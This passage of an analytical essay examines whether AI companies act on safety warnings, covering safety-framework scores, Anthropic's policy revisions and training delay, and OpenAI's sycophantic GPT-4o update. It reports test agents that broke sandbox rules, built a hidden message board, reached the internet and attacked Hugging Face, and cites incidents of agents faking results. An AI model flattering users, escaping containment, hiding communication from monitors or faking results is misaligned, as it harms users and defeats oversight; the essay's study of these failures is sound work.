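Turnover can also remove the people who favour safer practices, as in leogao's account of OpenAI. A company that hires safety staff to reassure the public could still change its practices, as the agency Tilcsik studied did, but only if those staff stay long enough to be promoted into jobs with authority over training and releases.

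### What carries over to a race

None of these organisations risked losing its position to a rival by changing. Cleaning one's hands takes seconds, the limit on residents' hours applied to every teaching hospital in the country, and a government agency has no competitors in the usual sense. The cases are therefore evidence about whether belief can overcome habit, hierarchy and inconvenience, but not competition. They are a better guide to whether an AI company will start its safety tests earlier, or act on the results, than to whether it will stop training models while others continue.

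For decisions of the first kind, the evidence does not fully support either side. Nurses in Geneva changed a routine without any sign that they had changed their minds, as the view that routines run without belief would predict. But that view does not easily explain why doctors with the same bottles did not do the same, or why Tilcsik's agency began to use a method it had been ignoring. At Bayshore, believers outnumbered opponents among the senior residents Kellogg interviewed, but the opponents won because every handover needed particular people to cooperate.

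The number of worried employees at an AI company is therefore a poor guide to what the company will do. It matters more whether they include the people whose cooperation a change requires. A longer safety test, for example, might require the cooperation of the head of the safety team, the manager who sets the release date and the executive who can overrule them both. An agreement among those three could achieve more than a hundred signatures from researchers who control none of these decisions.

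Yet at Anthropic, people who accept the danger already hold the most powerful posts, and the company has mostly kept building. Tilcsik's agency had a different outcome, but its new officials held a different kind of belief. They believed in a particular way of allocating money, so they knew what to do once they had the authority. Likewise, the residents at Advent wanted interns to hand over their work in the evening, and the Geneva campaign asked staff to use the bottle by the bed. Amodei's belief that AI is dangerous is less specific and doesn't determine when he should stop.

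Speed is another difference. The programme in Geneva took three years to raise compliance by 18 percentage points, and the agency's believers took years to gain influence. An AI company can release several models in that time, so a change that depends on retirements and promotions may come too late for the models its staff are most worried about.

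## Do companies under the same competitive pressure behave alike?

AI companies, unlike the hospitals and the government agency, provide a test of the view that competition determines what an organisation does. If that view is right, rivals under similar pressure should have similar practices, since a company that took costlier precautions than the others would fall behind. A company that holds back anyway should lose customers, investors or its competitive position.

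Differences between companies count against the first prediction only if they put a company at a competitive disadvantage. For example, one company can appoint a safety committee when its rival has none, while both still train their next models as fast as they can.

### Safety frameworks compared

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety frameworks of all twelve companies that had published one by December 2025, using 65 weighted criteria. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether a company defines how much risk it will accept. For each company and criterion, the researchers gave a score, quoted the text behind it and suggested improvements.

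Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling" by taking the best score any company achieved on each criterion. For example, if one company scored 80% and 20% on two equally weighted criteria and another scored 20% and 80%, both would average 50%, but the ceiling would be 80%. The actual ceiling was 54%, three times the median.

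| Area | Median company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governing decisions about risk | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest in governance, which covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them and who checks that staff carry them out. Anthropic scored 49% here, OpenAI 35%, Microsoft 25% and Amazon 21%. Only Anthropic gave any detail about an executive responsible for risk, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

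Competition explains this gap poorly. An auditor costs a large AI company very little and delays a model only if managers act on the findings. Companies can also copy governance from other industries, as Stelling and colleagues point out, whereas researchers are still developing ways to analyse the risks of frontier AI.

The frameworks look more alike on commitments that would slow a company down. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. Several also measure their risk against their competitors', which could let standards decline across the industry without any company appearing to fall behind.

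These scores measure what companies' documents say rather than how the companies behave. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that they assessed whether a commitment was present, not its quality. The 12 companies also face unequal pressure, since Microsoft and Amazon earn most of their money from other businesses. Anthropic and OpenAI are the closest match, but even their governance scores differ by 14 points.

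### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than written policies. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using published research, news reports and the companies' answers to a survey.

| Company | Overall | Governance and accountability | Existential safety |
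|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C− | D |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D− | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | F | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

Meta rose from sixth place in the previous edition, in winter 2025, to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Both are American companies competing in the same market, so competition alone does not explain why they moved in opposite directions.

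The three companies with the best grades also build some of the most capable models, which would be odd if safety reliably put companies at a disadvantage in the market. But success could allow companies to invest in safety, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, rather than result from it.

The grades depend on the judgement of seven reviewers, who have more to reward when a company publishes more. Ten of the 37 indicators are about sharing information. The index is also not fully independent of the framework scores, because the reviewers looked at the frameworks too.

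The leading companies did behave alike on one major commitment. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached certain red lines. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement. This shared retreat is the best evidence in either comparison for the view that competition determines practice, because companies with very different grades all backed away from the promise that would have put them at the greatest disadvantage.

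### The promise Anthropic withdrew

In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version, in 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of its danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Despite these exceptions, many people understood the promise as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

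In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the promise. The version in force since July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It gives the usual objection to pausing alone, that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

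Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. The company therefore gave up the promise because of pressure it expected, not because keeping it had already done the company too much harm. Settling the rules before a crisis may have been sensible, but the revision is better evidence of its leaders' beliefs about competition than of the actual effects of competition on the company.

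Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances, which depend on its competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will very soon have, a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
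| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

"Highly capable" means roughly that a model could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. Anthropic's test for this in AI research includes AI doubling the pace at which models improve. On 9 November 2026, the company wrote that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet this threshold. The next day, it told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

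Even so, neither of Anthropic's promises to delay seems to apply. The first requires clear evidence that no rival is close, but Anthropic's leaders say that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The second requires strong evidence that all the relevant rivals are safe. Anthropic has therefore kept its freedom to continue in the situation that worries people most, a close race between companies with mixed safety standards.

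Williams and Freund at first disliked the rewrite but came to see it more favourably. They thought Anthropic had been unlikely to pause anyway, and that the old promise gave it a reason to deny that a model had crossed a threshold. They also welcomed the Risk Reports that Anthropic now publishes, in which it has to explain why it thinks the benefits of continuing justify the risks. They worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. The retreat that the Future of Life Institute recorded five months later fits this concern, but it does not establish that anyone copied Anthropic.

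Barkett and colleagues proposed checking whether a company revises its policies because of new safety information or because of competition. The events around Anthropic's rewrite of its policy support both explanations. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work, but that it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that it had. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to argue in writing that it had dealt with the risks of misalignment. Two weeks later, the new policy replaced that threshold with a higher one and dropped the requirement.

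A company appears to be drifting when it removes a limit it is about to reach. But Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 even though it had concluded that the model was below the threshold. Later revisions strengthened some commitments and weakened others. In April Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of its governing bodies, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. In July it stopped promising to show the unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance, and promised to show them to at least 200 employees instead.

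Outsiders do not always agree with Anthropic's assessments of its own models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data for the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

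### Restraint that no policy required

The written policy is a poor guide to what Anthropic did next. In April 2026, less than two months after withdrawing the promise to pause, it refused to put Mythos Preview on general sale because the model was so good at hacking. This was one of Anthropic's most expensive safety decisions, yet the rewritten policy had no threshold for hacking, as Williams and Freund had pointed out.

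In October, Amodei wrote that by holding Mythos back from February to June, Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The blog Tech Trenches, which quotes his post, is sceptical of Anthropic's motives and notes that an unauthorised group got access to Mythos on the day it was announced. A developer can still use a model for research while keeping it from customers, so a late release can slow a company's sales more than its progress.

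*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, sets out two lists of Anthropic's choices, one from Amodei and one from Nathan Calvin, a critic he was replying to. Amodei's list includes the delay to Mythos, aggressive filters against biological misuse, a clash with the US Department of War, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, and support for export controls, which OpenAI was ceasing to support. Calvin's includes $500 billion of deals for computing power, heavy internal spending on speeding up AI research, the rewritten policy, and Anthropic's remark that "you can't do safety from second place".

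These lists are compatible because most of Amodei's examples concern who may use Anthropic's models and for what, while several of Calvin's concern how fast the company builds them. Anthropic appears to have considerable freedom over its sales, but to use much less of any freedom it has over its pace. thezvi accepts that Amodei's choices were expensive, but thinks that in several cases other considerations, some of them not obvious to the public, forced Anthropic to make them.

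Like Anthropic, OpenAI held back. It had paused some training after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and on 28 September it halted the rollout of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over concerns its researchers had raised. So the two closest rivals both slowed down somewhat in 2026, although each could expect its own delay to benefit the other.

Several AI companies had accidents in which models broke into outside organisations' systems during tests, but they did not all disclose them in the same way. According to a timeline in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Anthropic announced three such break-ins in July after reviewing 141,000 test runs. Google reported in September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, that its Gemini model had hacked into three companies in May.

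### The delay to Anthropic's next model

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic, which had planned to begin pretraining its next model that month, would wait until January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if it was not satisfied by January. The delay tests the competitive explanation more directly than Mythos does, because it affects how soon Anthropic has a stronger model at all. In February, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no single company could slow development without regulation, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

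Anthropic had to use staff and computers, as well as time, to improve safety. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees, including senior technical leaders, to alignment, security and related projects. It had also set up restricted computing clusters that make its models harder to steal, and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company paused the general release of new frontier models and that Amodei wrote of "costly delays".

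Anthropic had already disclosed part of this in its share prospectus on 26 October, which said it had delayed pretraining a new model for more than a month to protect it against theft. The company warned investors that such delays could hold back revenue and leave it behind competitors, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) describes. The November essay described what appears to be the same delay, presented it as responsible pacing, and gave better alignment as a second reason for it.

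Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date, will see the training start or can judge when the safety work is finished. The author believes that Anthropic delayed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but outsiders have only the company's word for how long the delay is. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The delay therefore did not affect the products it was selling at the time.

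The six-week delay probably does little to slow AI. Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues. Staff can keep improving their methods and existing models, then apply what they learn to the large run when it begins. Lifland expects a larger effect from Anthropic's separate 14-day wait before using new models for research, if the company keeps to it.

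Such an estimate depends on many uncertain assumptions, but other evidence also suggests that the delay is small. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If Anthropic stopped all its work for six weeks and then resumed at this pace, it would still make as much progress in a year as it would have made in 92 weeks at its earlier pace.

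If the restricted clusters prevent a rival or a criminal from stealing a model, they reduce the danger even if the next model arrives on almost the same date. The delay's value therefore depends on more than the number of days lost. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the clusters prevent theft.

### Whether the market punished restraint

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement and closed at $106.45, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. The rise is only weak evidence against the prediction that investors punish restraint.

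One reason is that many of the buyers were funds that track MSCI's global stock indexes. MSCI was adding Anthropic to those indexes at the close of trading that day, so the funds had to buy the shares. Tech Trenches reports that the shares were up only about 7% in the morning, when the delay was making headlines. Nobody can say how much of the final rise came from the index funds and how much from the essay.

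Since October, investors had also known about a delay of more than a month, so the price already reflected most of its cost. The main news on 30 November was that the delay would last at least six weeks, that Anthropic was holding back releases and that Amodei wanted new laws. Some investors may have liked the idea of new laws, because Anthropic could easily afford the testing that Amodei proposed, while a smaller company trying to catch up would find it a heavier burden.

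Anthropic's share price was unstable. The company's value had reached $2 trillion on its first day of trading and then fallen to around $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News. Still, if investors had thought a six-week delay would make Anthropic lose its position, the shares would probably have risen less, even with index funds buying. The rise is weak evidence that a company can delay briefly without losing its position, but it isn't evidence about longer delays.

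Customers may be a better guide than shareholders. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, just after the months when it held Mythos back. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi calls this a slowdown by the company's own standards and thinks Anthropic struggled compared with OpenAI. But he attributes the trouble to unpopular versions of Claude, how Fable retained customers' data and the quality of OpenAI's Astra. Some customers may have left because Mythos came late, but the company survived.

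### How much room a leading company has

Anthropic could have afforded a longer delay. According to thezvi's reading of the prospectus, it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion before its share sale brought in another $81 billion. It also took in more cash than it spent in the first half of the year. But it had promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, which it needs growing revenue to pay for. A company in this position can delay for six weeks without risking bankruptcy, though a year's delay might put it at risk.

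The prospectus also suggests that Anthropic does not intend to use much of this leeway. As thezvi reads it, the company would admit outside evaluators on its own but thinks any further slowing should be left to the industry as a whole. It also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it did not automate its own research.

The comparisons count against the claim that competition leaves a company no choice. With Mythos, Anthropic gave up months of its lead, OpenAI halted a rollout, and companies in the same market earned grades from C+ to F. The comparisons fit much better with the weaker claim that competition limits how long a leading company will hold back alone. Restraint so far has lasted weeks or a few months, and all four leading American companies have withdrawn or weakened promises that could have required more of it.

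Whether that is enough depends on the purpose. A few weeks can be enough to fix security flaws or improve a filter against misuse, and a few months gave the defenders of important software a head start on Mythos. Alignment needs far longer, an extra year or two by Amodei's estimate and many years by Lifland's. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a six-week delay uses up an eighth to a quarter of that lead.

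January will be a harder test. If the safety work is unfinished and OpenAI is already training a stronger model, Anthropic will have to choose between extending the delay, as Amodei said it would, and deciding that the work is good enough.

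## What happened when warnings were received

What Anthropic decides in January will depend partly on what its safety staff find, whether the news reaches its executives, and what the executives make of it. A company can lose a warning in four places, and the explanations disagree about which is the usual one:

- Nobody voices it, because the people who notice the danger are afraid to speak or think they are alone.
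- Someone voices it, but it never reaches anyone who could act on it, as can happen in Vaughan's structural secrecy.
- It reaches someone with authority, who judges the situation normal. Their routine may not treat it as a problem, or they may have got used to it by small steps.
- Someone with authority understands it and overrules it, because they fear falling behind a rival or sincerely think the risk is worth taking. The person who gave the warning has no power to stop them.

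OpenAI has published detailed reviews of two failures, a ChatGPT update in April 2025 and the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. In both cases, staff had noticed something wrong beforehand.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

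OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks made before the release of a model update. The model did well in automated tests of its skills and behaviour, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. But experienced staff also talked to each new model, in what the company called "vibe checks", and some of them said that this one felt slightly off. The company had no launch test for sycophancy, so it had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of a few people's impressions. It released the update, and later described this as the wrong call.

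Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the new version was too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

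Both accounts could be accurate if the Slack discussion never made it into the formal test results. In that case, the decision-makers did not see the diagnosis and overruled only a vague unease. If they had read the channel, they overruled a specific and correct objection. Staff spoke up in either case, so silence does not explain the release.

An earlier sign had come in March, when Sam Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. When OpenAI withdrew the April update, it went back to the March version, which Altman soon said was also too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not want to lose that version's improvements in maths, science and coding.

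This looks more like danger coming to seem normal. The April version embarrassed the company, and the March version may have seemed acceptable by comparison. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. The April update was available for only a few days, so it can't explain most of these cases.

### Numbers against impressions

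An invented example shows why good results from a user trial should not automatically outweigh the testers. Suppose that one update in ten has a serious fault in its behaviour, and that users like 90% of updates whether or not they are faulty, because people enjoy flattery. Testers think that 70% of the faulty updates feel off, but also 10% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 updates, the numbers are:

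| | Faulty | Sound |
|---|---|---|
| All updates | 100 | 900 |
| Users like the update | 90 | 810 |
| Users like it, but testers think it feels off | 63 | 81 |

Users' approval does not help here, because 10% of the updates they like are faulty, the same share as before the trial. When testers doubt an update, the chance that it is faulty rises to 63 out of 144, or 44%. A company that releases everything users like would release all 63 of these faulty updates.

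The real trial may have been misleading. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thinks contributed to the flattery. Its trials counted the same kind of ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to do well in them.

Testers can also be wrong. If they objected to half of the updates that had no fault, instead of 10%, the chance of a fault after an objection would be only about 13%, and releasing the update would be easier to defend. OpenAI has not said how often its testers' doubts had proved groundless.

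OpenAI's rules also gave some kinds of evidence more weight than others. Its safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. It used tests for problems such as deception more to track progress than to block launches. A tester who only had an impression that something was wrong therefore had to persuade someone to make an exception. After the withdrawal, the company promised to block launches over faults in a model's behaviour, even when the only evidence was people's judgement and the trial results looked good.

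Competition probably influenced what the company measured. By April 2025 the share of users who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure, and users were more likely to return to the sycophantic version. That October the head of ChatGPT told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen", and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. If a company judges each update largely by growth, it can put growth ahead of safety without any executive deciding to do so.

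### Six weeks of signals before the Hugging Face attack

The promise of 2025 covered launches. The next failure mainly involved a model that OpenAI never meant to release. In the summer of 2026 it was running a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well AI agents can find and exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to have no access to the internet and no contact with one another. The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August gives this sequence:

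| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules. | The leaders who handled the July incident remained unaware of the message board. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to agents in ExploitGym that were using the message board and moving through the network. | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. |
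| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that an intruder had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. | They took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and began blocking the weaknesses they knew of. |
| 7 July | | The tests resumed. |
| 11–13 July | Nobody noticed that agents were breaking into Hugging Face. | |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it. | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. |
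| 19–20 July | Another alert led to an investigation, which connected the agents to the attack. | OpenAI stopped the tests and told Hugging Face. |

In May, the warning seems to have got lost between teams. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post summarising the findings, concedes that weaknesses in how the company escalated early signs contributed to the incident. It does not explain whether the team that saw the agents told anyone else. If the team did report the behaviour, the warning got lost as it was passed up the company. Otherwise, the team may have been afraid to speak, or may have thought the behaviour was just a curiosity. Researchers who discuss superintelligence freely can still have no obvious person to tell about an odd log entry.

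The decision of 27 June was different, because the responders knew the essential facts, including that the agents were communicating and moving through the network. They judged that the test could go on. OpenAI has not given their reasons. One likely reason is that agents in ExploitGym are supposed to break into software, so an alert about agents probing a network could look like the test working as intended. This resembles Gioia's experience at Ford, where reports of burning cars did not meet the criteria for a problem.

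This case is weaker evidence for the normalisation of deviance, because nothing published shows that the June responders knew the agents had already broken the rules in May without causing an obvious disaster.

By 5 July the company was dealing with a serious break-in. It took the service offline that day and reported a flaw to the software's developer the next. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board or see why the agents' communication mattered, even though on-call staff had identified the board eight days earlier. Structural secrecy fits this case best, because the information had reached the people who respond to alerts but not their leaders. OpenAI's summary post mentions the May observation but omits the June alert, so someone who reads only the post would think communication had failed between a research team and the security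 staff.

The leaders therefore treated the incident as a software fault and repaired it, but did not deal with the agents' tendency to look for ways round the software. Rebuilding the service happened to erase the message board, but by 8 July the agents had found new ways to reach the internet and set up another board. OpenAI now thinks such behaviour does not fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incidents. A security team can follow its routine well and still miss a problem that is partly the responsibility of the people who train the model.

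Leaders who thought they had fixed a software fault had little reason to wait, which is enough to explain why the evaluations resumed after two days. Pressure to keep testing may also have contributed.

### Warnings that reached executives

In other cases, employees warned executives. The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (2026) describes emails that two employees sent to executives months before the attack. They worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said that no extra security measures followed, and that on other occasions their colleagues' concerns about testing were dismissed or addressed too slowly.

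This is the clearest example of people in authority overruling a warning, and they gave the schedule as their reason. The reporters saw the messages, but their sources are anonymous, and the article discloses that the newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes all such concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them, but did not dispute the exchange in the quoted reply.

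OpenAI's own findings support the substance of the complaint. The company already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and it used them on many training runs and on most of its internal coding. OpenAI admits they were not running on the tests that led to the attack. Monitoring also takes a lot of computing power, so an executive who turned down more of it was saving money as well as time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing power needed for the company's expanded system at roughly 20% of that used by the models it monitors.

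The emails don't show how dangerous the executives thought the tests were. They may have agreed that monitoring was poor but still considered an attack on another company far-fetched. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and resigned in October, blamed this kind of confidence. He is quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* describing a culture of "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". If Robinson is right, the executives' belief was sincere, and the race with other companies made it harder to question. One person's account of a culture can't establish what particular executives were thinking, but the schedule and the optimism could easily have reinforced each other.

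In February, outside safety experts also argued that OpenAI had released a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the protections against misalignment that its safety framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if a model with high hacking ability could also work independently for long periods, and said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown it could do so. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, points out that the agents in the July attack reportedly worked on their own for days. OpenAI may have read its framework correctly in February, but it could have done so without finding out whether it needed the protections.

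Security researchers who reported flaws had mixed experiences. After the firm Hacktron found a way into OpenAI's systems in July, Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, wrote that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. Stuckey later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September another researcher's report made no progress through the official channel until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company, who responded well. According to The New York Times, Stuckey and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made many of the daily decisions about security. If researchers need a personal contact to reach such people, their warnings will often not get through, even when those people are willing to listen.

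### What OpenAI paused and reorganised

After the attack, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release. In late August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while the company ran smaller ones to check the models' behaviour. Much of the work on Astra had to wait until OpenAI could move it to more secure systems.

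Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the pause as the first time the company had halted any development because of safety concerns. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". On 7 August it had separately concluded that Astra might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability, at which its framework required a pause. The Hugging Face accident and the written rule both gave OpenAI a reason to pause, so it is hard to tell whether either would have been enough alone.

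On 27 June, the responders let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. The company is also drawing up clearer rules for handling alerts, including when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve restarting it. Under the new rules, responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

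OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This may overstate how well the monitoring would have worked, because the company improved its monitors during the investigation, when it already knew what to look for. An early alert is also not enough, since staff investigated the one on 27 June and the break-in still happened two weeks after it.

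In September the new safeguards failed to keep OpenAI's latest model off the internet, and a review found other cases of unauthorised access that nobody had noticed. The company paused training of its most advanced models, then withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of its researchers' concerns.

This time the warning reached people with authority, who acted on it before the release. The executives now had a recent disaster in mind and were facing questions from investigators, so a similar warning might have worked even without the new rules or the 2025 promise to let human judgement block a launch.

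### The limits of a company's own account

The technical report is much more detailed about the agents than about the staff. It gives the minute at which agents first took certain steps, but not who decided on 27 June that the test could continue, what they compared it with, or who approved the restart on 7 July. The statement that the message board's existence was "not apparent" to leaders could mean that nobody told them, which would point to a failure to pass the warning on. It could also mean that the fact was in a long incident log they never read, which would point to a routine that did not pick it out as important. OpenAI says it is still reviewing the practices that shaped its response.

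OpenAI also had legal reasons to choose its words carefully. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company the week it published the report, and other states had asked it to preserve internal documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. A company in this position will prefer to describe weak processes rather than bad decisions by named people. The description may still be true, and OpenAI volunteered the embarrassing fact that its staff had looked into the June alert and let the test run.

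The outside review does not cover the observation in May, the alert in June or the response on 5 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days spent at OpenAI's offices studying how the agents behaved. OpenAI asked the investigators to cover only 7 to 13 July, as *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes.

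Even the list of incidents may be incomplete. On 11 September a group of AI researchers said they had found evidence that OpenAI's agents were responsible for a separate attack on a software service in May, according to Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*. METR has since recorded 44 incidents in which agents from major developers escaped from tests, faked results or acted against their users' intentions. It wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

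Reviews of this kind also cover an unusual set of warnings, because OpenAI wrote about the testers' unease and the June alert only after both turned out to matter. It has not published how many similar alerts its staff correctly dismissed. Without that number, nobody can tell whether the responders were careless on 27 June or made a reasonable judgement that went wrong. Concerns that nobody voiced leave no record, so the reviews would miss them even if they were common. OpenAI's internal messages contain answers to some of the other questions, and the state investigations may eventually make those messages public.

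## Which arrangements turn concern into changed decisions

Under OpenAI's new rule for severe alerts, responders must pause first unless they can quickly rule out a real problem. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. The on-call staff who let the test continue on 27 June needed a reason to stop it. At NASA, too, the burden had been on the people who urged caution.

### Authority to stop work

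A worried person who has the authority to stop work can act without persuading anyone first. Toyota gives this authority to every worker on its assembly lines. A worker who sees a fault pulls a cord, and a team leader comes to help. The line stops only if they can't fix the fault before the car reaches the next station. Most pulls cause little disruption, so workers can pull the cord even when they are unsure.

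Stopping is more expensive in offshore drilling. Companies there commonly let anyone on a rig stop work they consider dangerous, and US regulators made this policy compulsory in 2013. The authority to stop work helps only if people recognise the danger. The crew of Deepwater Horizon already had this authority in April 2010, when a pressure test suggested that their well in the Gulf of Mexico was not sealed. The people running the test accepted a mistaken explanation for the abnormal reading and carried on. The well blew out that evening and 11 people died.

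It is hard to say how many accidents the authority to stop work prevents, because a successful stop leaves no accident to count. At an AI company, pausing a safety test for an hour is a small interruption, like pulling the cord on a Toyota assembly line. Halting a large training run leaves expensive computers idle and disrupts several teams' plans, so people will want to be much surer before they do it.

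A decision to stop can also fail because others refuse to accept it. OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so in November 2023. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned, and Altman was back within five days. The board had not given safety as its reason, so this was not a direct test of a safety veto. But a board that could lose nearly all its staff would probably find a long pause just as hard to enforce.

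### Rules fixed in advance

Without a rule, someone has to decide to stop a project partway through, when a launch date is close and colleagues are waiting. An organisation can instead set a rule for stopping projects before anyone knows whose project it will delay.

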